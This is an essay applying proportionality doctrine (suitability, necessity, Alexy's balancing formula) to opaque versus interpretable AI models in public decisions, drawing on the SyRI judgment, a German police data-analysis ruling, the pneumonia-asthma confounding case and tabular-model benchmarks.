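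Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew this and usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data were accurate, and the prediction that these patients were at low risk was correct as long as hospitals kept giving them intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that kept their death rate low.

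The arithmetic is that of an omitted variable, for which Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula. In a simple additive model, and with invented numbers, suppose that asthma raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points, that intensive care lowers it by 15, and that asthma patients are 60 points more likely to receive intensive care. If the model leaves out the treatment, the apparent effect of asthma is

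5 + (−15 × 0.6) = −4.

Asthma then seems to lower the risk by 4 points. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would only seem to confirm this mistaken result, and so would the usual testing on held-back data, because the held-back patients had received the same care.

The researchers suspected that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they chose a less accurate but readable model for use with patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem in a network once they knew about it, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

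A defender of outcome data can point out that a trial in real use would have exposed the mistake, but it would have done so through the deaths of patients. In other cases, a test in a new place is enough and harms nobody. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of models that detect pneumonia in X-rays. The models could exploit signs of which hospital had taken the image, and testing them at other hospitals showed that their performance dropped.

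A more recent trial shows another way for good test results to mislead. Bean and colleagues (2026), whose study Mukundan and colleagues summarise, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when the researchers tested them alone. But people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual sources, partly because users left out information and the models misread what they wrote. Unlike in the asthma case, nothing suggests that the models had learned a false pattern. The tests had relied on complete descriptions of symptoms, which real users did not provide. The researchers discovered this by testing the models with users, without examining the models' internals. The benefits office should likewise test its model with the caseworkers who will act on the scores.

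### When suitability demands interpretability evidence

For a system like the city's, the suitability step requires no interpretability evidence if the outcome data are good. Each check soon shows whether the recipient was overpaid. A needless check is a nuisance, but the city can stop the programme before it does lasting damage. If the model beats random selection among current recipients, both overall and in each large group, and continues to do so each year, a court can find that it contributes to the aim. The court would consider whether the scorecard would do nearly as well at the necessity step.

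Outcome data are much weaker where the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a prison keeps a man in custody because a tool rates him as dangerous, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended. Overestimates of risk therefore go undetected, while an underestimate may show up as a new crime. Banks likewise cannot learn whether the loan applicants they refuse would have repaid. In the pneumonia case the outcome would have been visible, but too late to help the patients.

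In these situations, the deployer needs to know what the model relies on. The useful evidence is an account of the whole model that states which inputs raise or lower the scores, by roughly how much, and for whom. It must be detailed enough for someone who knows the field to notice an entry like the one for asthma and ask whether the pattern will hold once officials act on it. Engineers can then remove the suspect input, retrain the model and see what changes. An explanation of one person's score would be much less useful here, because a single case seldom shows whether a pattern is general. An account from a post-hoc method must also be faithful to the model, since an unfaithful one could omit the entry that a doctor would have questioned.

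No court has demanded such an account at the suitability step, and few are likely to, because the threshold is low. A judge could accept that a model with good results on past records has a plausible connection to its aim, and leave any doubts to the balancing step. The argument for demanding more is strongest under the German rule that the state may not simply resolve factual doubts against people whose rights it seriously limits. Under that rule, a prison service that cannot observe its errors or say what its model relies on would have little evidence to answer such doubts.

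## Necessity and the more interpretable alternative

Both the opaque model and the scorecard pass the suitability step. The necessity step, the search for a less intrusive alternative, requires a court to compare them. A recipient whom the opaque model selected could argue as follows:

1. A model's opacity adds to the interference with her rights, because nobody can properly check what the model did with her data.
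2. An interpretable model for the same task is therefore less intrusive.
3. The 12-factor scorecard serves the city's aim equally well.
4. So the opaque model is unnecessary, and the city may not use it on her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three are open to dispute. The argument is also largely untested. The Federal Constitutional Court considered a closely related issue in 2023 but had no second model to compare.

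### Whether opacity adds to the interference

The German judgment supports the first premise, since the court treated difficulty of scrutiny as adding to the severity of the interference. The District Court of The Hague reached a similar result by different reasoning in 2020, when it ruled against SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to predict social security fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court could not conclude that the interference with private life was necessary and proportionate, because the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation did not disclose the risk model, the type of algorithm, the method of analysis or the facts that could justify treating someone as a higher risk. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that this lack of explanation prevented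 people from challenging their risk reports and the court from verifying that the system did not discriminate.

The German judges treated opacity as increasing the harm to the person, while the Dutch judges found that it left the state unable to justify the harm, whatever its size. A claimant may find the Dutch reasoning easier to use, because she does not have to show how much the opacity harmed her. But the Hague court objected to what the state withheld, so the scorecard is less intrusive only if the city shows it to someone who can contest it, at least the court.

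The city could reply that a benefit check is the same whichever model triggered it. A recipient who sends in her payslips and hears nothing further has lost little because the model was opaque. This reply has some force for benefit checks, but much less where the output itself causes the harm, as when a score keeps someone in prison.

### Whether the interpretable model intrudes less

An interpretable model can be more intrusive than an opaque one. For example, a scorecard could openly award points for nationality. A court therefore has to compare the two measures as a whole, including the data they use and the people they affect.

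The city's scorecard needs only 12 facts about each recipient, an advantage if the opaque model uses hundreds. But it sends caseworkers to 4,050 correctly paid people instead of 4,000. Under the German rule, a milder alternative must put no greater burden on third parties, and the city could argue that the scorecard fails this test because of the 50 extra people. A judge might well think 50 in 4,000 too few to matter, although the rule as stated makes no exception for small numbers.

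Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models on a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify those who had had a heart attack. One was a readable model called an explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM learns a curve for each input showing how much that input raises or lowers the score, then adds the curves together, along with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. It is more complicated than a scorecard, but a person can still look up what each input contributed.

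With one threshold for everybody, the EBM detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks and only 75.4% of the women's. The researchers could see in the model that sex affected its predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. When they deleted every term that involved sex, a gap of about 4 points remained because other inputs stood in for sex. Editing the terms and then adjusting each group's starting score reduced the gap to about 1 point. However, separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked for XGBoost, an opaque model built from many decision trees. The researchers therefore did not need the readable model to repair the disparity, but it let them see the source, which is an advantage for someone who suspects discrimination and has to prove it.

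### "Less" or "least" intrusive

Courts and scholars disagree about how far the search for alternatives must go. In *Necessity*, Barak (2012) says the legislator must choose, from all the means that may advance the purpose, the one that would least limit the right. In two 2012 judgments that Lavrysen (2018) compares, the European Court of Human Rights required authorities to choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice" to rights, and to rule out any alternative that would cause "less damage" while fulfilling the same aim.

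Taken literally, the two formulas have nearly the same effect. If a measure fails whenever a milder and equally effective alternative exists, only the mildest can pass. Judge Lemmens of the Strasbourg court objected to the rule in 2018 because it leaves national authorities no choice between different ways of meeting their obligations. He would treat the failure to adopt a less restrictive measure as one factor among others.

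EU data protection law seems to contain both standards, which Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen discuss in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025). According to LSTS, their research group in Brussels, "less intrusive" applies when a company relies on its legitimate interests to process data, and "least intrusive" applies to data minimisation, the duty to use no more data than the purpose needs. The EDPS also tells lawmakers, in a checklist for new measures, to choose the option that is effective and least intrusive. A private lender could have to meet both standards for the same model.

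The choice between "less" and "least" determines how many models the deployer of an AI system has to consider. Under "less", the claimant can name the scorecard, and the parties can argue about that one model. Under "least", the city would have to show that no adequate model is easier to scrutinise than its own. Even the 12-factor scorecard would fail if one with eight factors performed as well. Nobody can examine every possible model, so no deployer could prove that it met a strict "least" standard.

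The Strasbourg court often applies a more manageable version of the test, which Lavrysen calls procedural, and asks whether the authorities considered alternatives at all. In *Gülbahar Özer and Yusuf Özer v. Turkey* (2018), officials refused to let parents bury their children in the city of Batman and gave no reasons. The court found a violation largely because neither the officials nor the national courts had considered the alternatives. A city that had never tried a scorecard could lose on the same ground, even if the comparison would have favored its opaque model. But Lemmens connected this duty to the "egregious" character of the measures in that case, and a request for payslips is much less serious. Lavrysen concluded in 2018 that the court had not settled when the duty is decisive.

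### How much accuracy the alternative may lose

The scorecard finds 95% of the overpayments that the opaque model finds. Under the German rule this is not enough, because the alternative must clearly be as effective in every respect. Under the Canadian rule it probably is enough, because the scorecard would still achieve the objective in a real and substantial manner. The British test also allows some loss of effectiveness, since Lord Reed asked in *Bank Mellat* whether a milder measure would "unacceptably" compromise the aim.

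Where the law tolerates some loss, someone has to decide how much. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set their margin at 0.005 AUROC before they compared the models. In their study, AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. Setting the margin first is good practice because it stops anyone from choosing one that produces the result they want. But 0.005 has no legal meaning. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025), in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, argue that an organisation cannot show it has met a legal obligation with a metric value alone. It has to give legal reasons for the metrics and values it accepts, and document them.

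A court would do better to measure the margin by its effect on the aim. If an average overpayment is €1,000, using the scorecard loses the city €50,000 a year. The city may well spend more than that on testing and explaining the opaque model, and then the scorecard would protect public money at least as well. The same 5% margin would be much harder to accept in a system used to find children in danger.

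### What 1,000 checks can prove

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows the true results. A real city has to estimate them. Suppose it checks 1,000 of the people each model flags and finds 200 overpayments with the opaque model and 190 with the scorecard. The hit rates are 20% and 19%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0177,

or 1.77 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, so it runs from about −2.5 to +4.5 points. The opaque model might be considerably better than the scorecard, or somewhat worse.

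A larger test would narrow the interval, but slowly. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the city would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) / 0.01² ≈ 24,600

checks for each model. That is about 49,200 checks in all, or nearly ten years of the city's entire capacity.

With the smaller test, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. The claimant cannot prove that the scorecard is as effective, because the results are compatible with a shortfall of 4.5 points, or more than a fifth of the overpayments. The city cannot prove that the scorecard is less effective, because the results are also compatible with it being better.

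Courts and regulators often place the burden on the party that interferes, as Canadian courts do under *Oakes*. According to EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law*, the CJEU has ruled that national law must oblige the police to verify and demonstrate that collecting biometric data is strictly necessary, including that milder measures would not suffice. Private companies can face a similar demand. Sill, writing for the law firm Jalsovszky, describes several decisions that rejected a company's reliance on legitimate interest because it could not show that no less data-intensive alternative existed. German law is more favourable to the state because an alternative that is only possibly as effective does not count, but it resolves factual doubts in the claimant's favour where the interference is serious.

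A judge need not insist on 95% confidence, which is a scientific convention. In civil cases, many courts ask only what is more likely than not. If nothing else is known about the two models, the same test makes it about 71% likely that the opaque model is better, and also about 71% likely that any advantage is smaller than two points. On that standard, the city would win if the court tolerates no loss and the claimant would win if it tolerates a loss of two points, so the result depends more on how much loss the court tolerates than on the burden of proof.

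The city could also design a better test by checking only the people whom one model flags and the other doesn't, since checking people flagged by both can't show which model is better. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 people on each list are on both. The difference of 50 overpayments must then come from the remaining 1,000 on each list, with perhaps 150 overpayments among those flagged only by the opaque model and 100 among those flagged only by the scorecard. This difference, 15% against 10%, is much easier to detect than the difference between the full lists. About 700 checks on each side would give the same 80% chance of detecting it, and the city could do all 1,400 in four months. The claimant could not run such a test, because she has neither model and no power to check anyone, which is a strong practical reason for placing the burden on the city.

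### The accuracy gap on tabular data

Benefits, credit and criminal records mostly come as tables. The best-known argument for using interpretable models on such data is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. She suggested a possible rule against deploying one for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well, which resembles the necessity test itself. She also suggested a milder rule requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, which resembles the Strasbourg court's duty to consider alternatives.

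Opaque models have improved a great deal since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing competition between methods on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The strongest newcomers are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial or real tables that can make predictions on a new table without further training. The table shows four of the 99 entries listed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), with win rates calculated from the ratings.

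| Method | Type | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model, opaque | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Many decision trees, opaque | 1,411 | 71% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Interpretable | 1,254 | – |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Interpretable | 988 | 18% |

On this evidence, a deployer who wants the highest possible accuracy will nearly always choose an opaque model. But a court applying the necessity test needs to know how much more accurate that model is, which Elo ratings don't measure. They count wins and ignore the margin, so a model that always wins by a small margin gets the same rating as one that always wins by a large one.

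Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the EBM scored almost as well as the best of the ten models they tested. After they removed two inputs that patients acquire only after a diagnosis, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best model, a foundation model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. Even logistic regression, a simple linear method, reached 0.8405. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the spread between the best and worst models. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. However, TabICL and the other foundation model in the study are no longer among the strongest. TabICL's rating in the TabArena list is 1,303, only a little above the EBM's, so the study doesn't show whether the current leaders would do noticeably better on the same survey.

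Other data produce large gaps between models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score from 0 to 1. On one, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97, but a decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.93. A deployer who tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have wrongly concluded that interpretable models were useless for the task.

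It is hard to know in advance which interpretable method to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. But on tasks that sort cases into two classes, like the benefits office's, the other methods had no stable order, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best. The study included no opaque models, so it does not measure the performance gap between them and interpretable ones. It limited the search for good settings to 100 minutes of computing and the final training to five minutes, so a city could hardly argue that comparing several methods was too expensive.

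The gap may widen as foundation models spread. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) warns of a loss of interpretability as they begin to replace more transparent methods. But opaque models can also help engineers build better interpretable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a foundation model to find the pairs of inputs that an EBM-like model should include. According to *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, some banks and insurers already train an opaque "challenger" model for comparison and to choose inputs, but use an interpretable model for decisions about customers. The city could use its opaque model in the same way, and comparing the two would show how much the scorecard misses.

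General claims about the gap are therefore weak evidence in court. Neither Rudin's experience nor a vendor's place on a leaderboard shows whether the scorecard is good enough. The parties need results for both models on the city's own recipients.

### Predictive multiplicity

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a simpler model that does as well. For many tasks, researchers can train several equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently, which they call predictive multiplicity. They call the whole collection of nearly equal models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it relative to a reference model *f*₀ and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model *f* of a chosen type for which

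error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*₀) + ε.

The tolerance depends on the application, so for legal purposes it is the margin of lost accuracy discussed above. If error is measured as the share of checks that are needless, the opaque model has an error of 80% and the scorecard 81%. The scorecard therefore belongs to the set if the tolerance is one percentage point, but not if it is half a point.

Large Rashomon sets tend to arise where the data are noisy, as *VAR* (2025) explains. Whether a person reoffends or forgets to report a change of income depends partly on events that no record contains. Beyond a certain point, making a model more complex therefore doesn't improve its accuracy, and many different models are about equally accurate. The more varied these models are, the better the chance that one of them is simple. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026)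 gives criminal recidivism as an example of a noisy task where equally accurate models are common. The argument for looking for a scorecard is therefore quite strong in recidivism prediction, where people can lose their liberty.

But multiplicity makes it likely, not certain, that a simple model will perform as well as a complex one. Even if a thousand neural networks perform equally well, there may be no scorecard that matches them, so someone has to search for one. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes that researchers can list all the near-optimal models of certain simple types, including sparse scoring systems and decision trees with few branches. If the city ran such a search and the best scorecard performed much worse than the opaque model, it would have good evidence that it needs the opaque model. If it found a scorecard within the margin, it would have a hard time explaining why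 it did not use that scorecard.

The same theory creates a difficulty for the claimant's preferred alternative. If the two models share 4,000 names, they disagree about 2,000 people, and switching to the scorecard would exchange one group of 1,000 for another. Some of the newly selected people might ask why they were chosen when an equally good model had not chosen them. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose ways to reduce such disagreements, after which developers can train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions. It is not hard to estimate how many people such disagreements affect. In the experiments in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models closely matched the level of disagreement among roughly two million decision trees. Such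 estimates do not establish whether the disagreement is itself a reason to set a decision aside.

### Images, speech and free text

For some tasks nobody can offer an interpretable model of similar accuracy. A photograph consists of millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself, so no scorecard can recognise a face from them. The ICO accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque. A claimant who argues that the police should use an interpretable face-matching model cannot name one of similar accuracy, so her argument fails at the third premise.

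The claimant may still have other alternatives, because the necessity test compares measures, not only models. EDRi gives the example of a police force that could do without the AI system by establishing a person's identity from an identity card instead of biometric data. If the deployer needs AI to process text or images, it can often limit what the opaque model does. A language model could read a scanned payslip and enter the monthly income, and a published rule could then decide whether the income is too high. The claimant can check that number against her payslip without understanding how the model read it. This arrangement is plainly less intrusive than a model that reads the whole file and returns a risk score, and for many administrative decisions it would serve the aim equally well.

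A deployer also cannot avoid the comparison just by adding text or sensor data to a credit score. For decisions about individuals, the ICO recommends treating social media text and mobile phone signals like other social data, for which it advises organisations to choose interpretable models and avoid black boxes. This guidance is not law, but it would help a claimant argue that a lender could have left out the social media posts and used a scorecard.

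### Human officials as the comparator

A defender of the opaque model may object that caseworkers are opaque too. They choose files on instinct and cannot always say why, and the law has long tolerated this. It seems inconsistent to require explanations for the model's choices when caseworkers never gave them for their own.

The objection does little to answer the claimant with the scorecard, who argues only that a better option exists, though it is a good answer to anyone who thinks an opaque decision is always unlawful. The scorecard is no less available or accurate because caseworkers are opaque.

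The objection does show that the existing human process belongs in the comparison. Mukundan and colleagues argue that proportionality should compare practicable courses of action in the intended setting, including existing practice and less intrusive alternatives. Suppose the city's caseworkers would find 600 overpayments if they chose 5,000 files themselves. They would not be as effective as the opaque model, so the necessity test would give the city no reason to return to manual selection. If they would find 1,000 and could answer questions about their choices, the city would struggle to show that it needs the model. For handwritten letters and other material that no interpretable model can process, human readers may be the only serious alternative.

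It is also unclear whether a caseworker or a model is harder to scrutinise. A caseworker who testifies may not know her real reasons or may conceal them. Experts can rerun a model on the same file with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. A city that refuses experts this access gives up the main advantage its model has over a person. A fault in the model also affects all 100,000 recipients in the same way, while one prejudiced caseworker affects only the files she handles.

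Human selection is not necessarily the milder measure. Caseworkers who have to read thousands of files to decide whom to check see much private information about people who have done nothing wrong. A model that scores the same files and shows staff only those it selects may intrude less in this respect.

### The questions in the Assessment Aid

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions that a deployer can use to compare alternatives before building anything. It comes from the Technology Advisory Panel (TAP), which advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the British body that oversees the use of surveillance powers. The four-page document covers each stage in the life of an AI model, from the first concept to the use of the results. The panel intends it for AI models in general, not only for surveillance.

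Several of the questions bear on necessity. At the concept stage, the panel asks whether the model is a new capability or a replacement, which identifies the existing process to compare it with. It then asks why AI is more appropriate than any other automated approach, and "why is a rules based approach not suitable?" The benefits office could not answer this properly without testing something like the scorecard. At the development stage, the panel asks about concerns over "random training algorithms", a source of predictive multiplicity, and whether developers could reduce the human inspection of data. At the operation stage, it asks how understandable and actionable the results are.

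The panel states that the aid "is not the legal test of proportionality" under the Investigatory Powers Act, that it does not represent IPCO policy, and that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers. The aid therefore sets no margin for lost accuracy and assigns no burden of proof, the two points on which the benefits case depends. Its example questions for the overall evaluation do not mention simpler methods again, so a deployer could complete that part without mentioning the scorecard.

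A dated record that the city tried three interpretable methods, measured how much worse they performed on its own cases and explained why the loss was too great would be strong evidence in court that it met a duty to consider alternatives. The record would also give the claimant figures to dispute. Without one, the city will have to make the comparison during the litigation, when a judge has good reason to suspect that it is justifying a choice it had already made.

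## Balancing and the certainty that high stakes require

Suppose the city compares the models properly and shows that no scorecard comes close enough to its opaque model. The model then passes the necessity step, and the court must weigh the money recovered against the harm to the people checked. Alexy's theory of this last step requires more certain premises for a graver interference. If courts applied this rule to AI systems, the stakes of a decision would determine how much the deployer has to prove.

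### Alexy's two laws

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) sets out two laws of balancing. Under the first, the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The judge grades the damage to the right, then the importance of the aim, and then compares them. The aim's importance depends on how much it would suffer if the state did not interfere, so the judge is comparing two losses.

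One of his examples is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" in one issue and a "cripple" in a later one. A court ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with freedom of expression. "Born Murderer" belonged to a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth and harmed the officer moderately at most, so it could not justify damages. The court let the award stand for "cripple" because the word was humiliating and harmed him seriously.

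Under the second law, which concerns knowledge, the more an interference weighs, "the greater must be the certainty of its underlying premisses". A city that asks people for their payslips could therefore rely on less certain evidence than a prison that keeps a man in custody. The German rule on factual doubts in the coronavirus case is closely related. Both rules determine how certain the premises must be, but neither mentions explanations of a model, so the parties still have to work out which evidence would provide that certainty.

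### The weight formula

Alexy combines the two laws in a formula:

W = (I₁ · W₁ · R₁) / (I₂ · W₂ · R₂)

Side 1 is the right and side 2 is the aim. I is the intensity of the loss on each side, and W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights (the importance of the right and the aim apart from this case). R is the reliability of the factual premises. The result, W, is the weight of the right relative to the aim in this case. The right prevails if W is above 1, and the measure stands if W is below 1.

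Intensities and abstract weights can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 if the premises are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are only not evidently false. Alexy based the three reliability classes on the three levels of strictness the German court uses to review a legislature's factual assumptions.

If a system interferes moderately with a right of moderate abstract weight, and nobody doubts that the interference occurs, the right's side is 2 · 2 · 1 = 4. Without the system the aim would suffer a serious loss, and its abstract weight is also moderate, so its side is 4 · 2 · R₂, where R₂ is the reliability of the premises about the system's benefits. If those premises are reliable, W is 4/8 and the measure stands. If they are plausible, W is 4/4, a tie. If they are only not evidently false, W is 4/2 and the right prevails. Only the evidence for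 the system's benefits differs between the three cases.

Balancing does not determine a result in a tie. Alexy treats this as discretion, which helps divide power between the constitutional court and the legislature. A parliament that had authorised the system would presumably keep it. It is less clear that a city office that bought the software without any vote should benefit from a tie, because the usual reason for deference is parliament's democratic standing.

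The city's hit rate of 20% affects I₂, because it helps to determine how much the aim would lose without the model. R₂ depends on how well the city has established that rate, not on how high the rate is. A hit rate of 20% that the city measures against random checks every year could count as reliable, while a vendor's claim of 90%, never tested on the city's own recipients, might count only as "not evidently false".

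### How the stakes set the evidence

If the abstract weights are equal and the interference is certain, the formula reduces to I₁ / (I₂ · R₂). For an aim of serious importance (I₂ = 4), it gives these values:

| Interference | Reliable premises | Plausible premises | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/4, measure stands | 1/2, measure stands | 1, tie |
| Moderate | 1/2, measure stands | 1, tie | 2, right prevails |
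| Serious | 1, tie | 2, right prevails | 4, right prevails |

A deployer can win with plausible premises if its system interferes lightly with a right, but it needs reliable premises if the interference is moderate. If the interference is serious, even reliable premises only produce a tie, and the state needs an aim with a greater abstract weight than the right to win. Alexy's example is life, which weighs more than the general freedom to act as one likes.

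The importance of the aim counts as much as the harm. Recovering about €1 million a year is perhaps a moderate aim for a city, and asking someone for payslips is a light interference. The formula then gives 1/2 if the premises are reliable and a tie if they are only plausible. Comparing annual results with random checks would probably be enough to make the premises reliable.

### Which premises need evidence about the model's workings

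Alexy's formula has one reliability value, R, for each side, but the case for an AI system depends on several premises, and Alexy does not say how to combine them. If the justification needs every premise, a court should set R by the least reliable one, because strong evidence that a model finds overpayments does not show that it treats people equally.

Outcome data are the best evidence that the model finds overpayments, but they are weaker evidence that it will continue to do so. An account of what the model relies on helps in judging whether it will, as it did with the pneumonia models.

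Results by group can show whether errors fall mostly on one group, but an authority that does not record ethnicity cannot break its results down by ethnic group. It could recruit volunteers for a separate test, or it could examine which inputs matter and what they stand for. The second option depends much more on interpretability.

The hardest thing to show is that neither a forbidden factor nor a mistake in a particular person's file caused the model to flag her. Aggregate results cannot show this, since a model that is right about 99 people in 100 may still be wrong about her for a reason that the average does not reveal. Rerunning her file with one fact changed answers only part of the question. An explanation of the model's decision can answer more of it, but an unfaithful explanation adds nothing to R, however convincing it sounds.

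Evidence about how the model works also helps show how severe the interference is. A model trained to predict overpayments might infer along the way that someone is ill or has separated from her husband. A model that makes such inferences intrudes more than one that adds up payslips, but the hit rate would be the same either way.

For payslip requests, the city could therefore establish most of what it needs with outcome data. A prison could not, because it cannot see when it has overestimated a risk, and detention is so serious that the prison's premises must be reliable. Under the second law, the case for interpretability evidence is therefore strongest in decisions about liberty. This conclusion is an inference that no court has adopted.

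### SyRI

The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because nobody outside the government could check the premises it relied on. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) is a first-instance judgment on legislation that let municipalities, the tax administration and other bodies link their files to find fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

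According to the State, a risk model gave points for each indicator of fraud, with more points for less probable indicators. A score above a fixed cut-off was a potential hit, which analysts reviewed before the minister issued a risk report. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

On this description SyRI was close to a scorecard, and the State called it a simple decision tree. But the State refused to disclose the model or its indicators, because citizens might then adjust their conduct. It gave the judges no other information they could verify, so they concluded that they could not assess whether the State had described SyRI correctly. They accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time but noted that the legislation allowed for it.

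The judges accepted the State's aim of fighting fraud. The State had cited uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that the SyRI projects had achieved nothing, but the judges replied that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to establish a measure's effectiveness in advance.

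The State lost because the court found no fair balance between the aim and private life. The State said it had validated its risk models and verified the indicators, but the court could not check either. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the State had dealt with this risk. Human review of the hits did not reassure them, because the State also kept secret how analysts made the final selection.

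Besides secrecy, The Hague District Court objected to the amount of data and to the lack of an independent check, before each project, on whether the project needed all of it. The court considered these circumstances together, so it is uncertain whether secrecy alone would have decided the case. It also left the State an alternative to disclosure, because it found that the legislation lacked insight into the model "or at least" further legal safeguards to compensate. An audit by an independent body with full access might have been such a safeguard, although the court did not say so.

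### Doubts about the harm

The SyRI judgment fits Alexy's second law better than it fits his formula. In the formula, uncertainty weakens whichever side depends on the uncertain premise. Much of the judges' uncertainty was about how badly the system might treat people, so under the formula it would have weakened the right's side.

If claimants allege serious discrimination but can show only that it is plausible, because the state will not reveal the model, the right's side is 4 · 2 · 1/2 = 4, the same as for a proven moderate interference. If the state conceals even more, so that the allegation is merely not evidently false, the right's side falls to 4 · 2 · 1/4 = 2, and the state would thus improve its position by hiding evidence.

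The Hague judges did the opposite and held the uncertainty against the State. This was the better approach, since the State had caused the uncertainty and could have removed it. A court using the formula could reach the same result by setting R₁ at 1 whenever the deployer withholds the evidence. *Una vez más*, an article that proposes a different version of the formula, reports a consensus on the content of the two laws but considers their mathematical expression highly open to criticism.

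It is harder to say who should bear the uncertainty when nobody has hidden anything. A provider may disclose every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to say whether the network discriminates through proxies for origin. Even if the deployer has been as open as possible, it chose the model, and the affected person had no say. The second law also supports the affected person, because it requires the interfering party to show greater certainty as the stakes rise.

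### The German judgment on police data analysis

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered how difficult software is to check when it assessed the harm from police laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police used hessenDATA, a version of the American company Palantir's Gotham software. According to the state's interior ministry, 2,099 people had access to it and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, the police were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The court ruled on this precautionary power and on a similar one in Hamburg, which the police there had not yet used.

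The judges held that the severity of the interference depends mainly on which data the police may use and which methods they may apply to it. Searching several databases for a known person's details is a relatively minor interference. It is more serious if the software looks for statistical anomalies without a search term based on known facts, and particularly serious if the software itself assesses how dangerous someone is.

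The court assessed what the laws permitted, including uses that the police did not make or that were not yet technically possible. Hamburg's legislature had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not mean self-learning algorithms. The judges found no significant difference between the two words.

The severity of the interference then determines what grounds the police need. For a serious interference, they need both an identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest to protect, such as life or liberty. For a less serious one, either a particularly weighty interest or an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight can be enough. If the software only finds faster what officers could have found by hand, the ordinary limits on using data for a new purpose may suffice.

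A danger is identifiable if specific facts indicate what kind of incident may occur, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is involved. "Assumptions based on general experience alone are not sufficient." The rule closely resembles Alexy's second law because a graver method requires more certain facts. But those facts are about the danger, so the police could meet the requirement without knowing anything about how the software works.

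A risk score could hardly provide the missing facts, because it comes from patterns in other people's cases, which looks very much like general experience. The police also need their grounds before they run the analysis. The court did not discuss scores in this context, so this is an inference from its definition.

Evidence about the software matters for the safeguards. In each case, the police must justify in writing why they are analysing particular datasets. More complex forms of matching need safeguards against high error rates, which may include a statutory duty to monitor how the software performs over time. The Federal Constitutional Court did not specify these safeguards. It also did not examine whether existing procedures were sufficient for AI, because the complainants had not substantiated that point.

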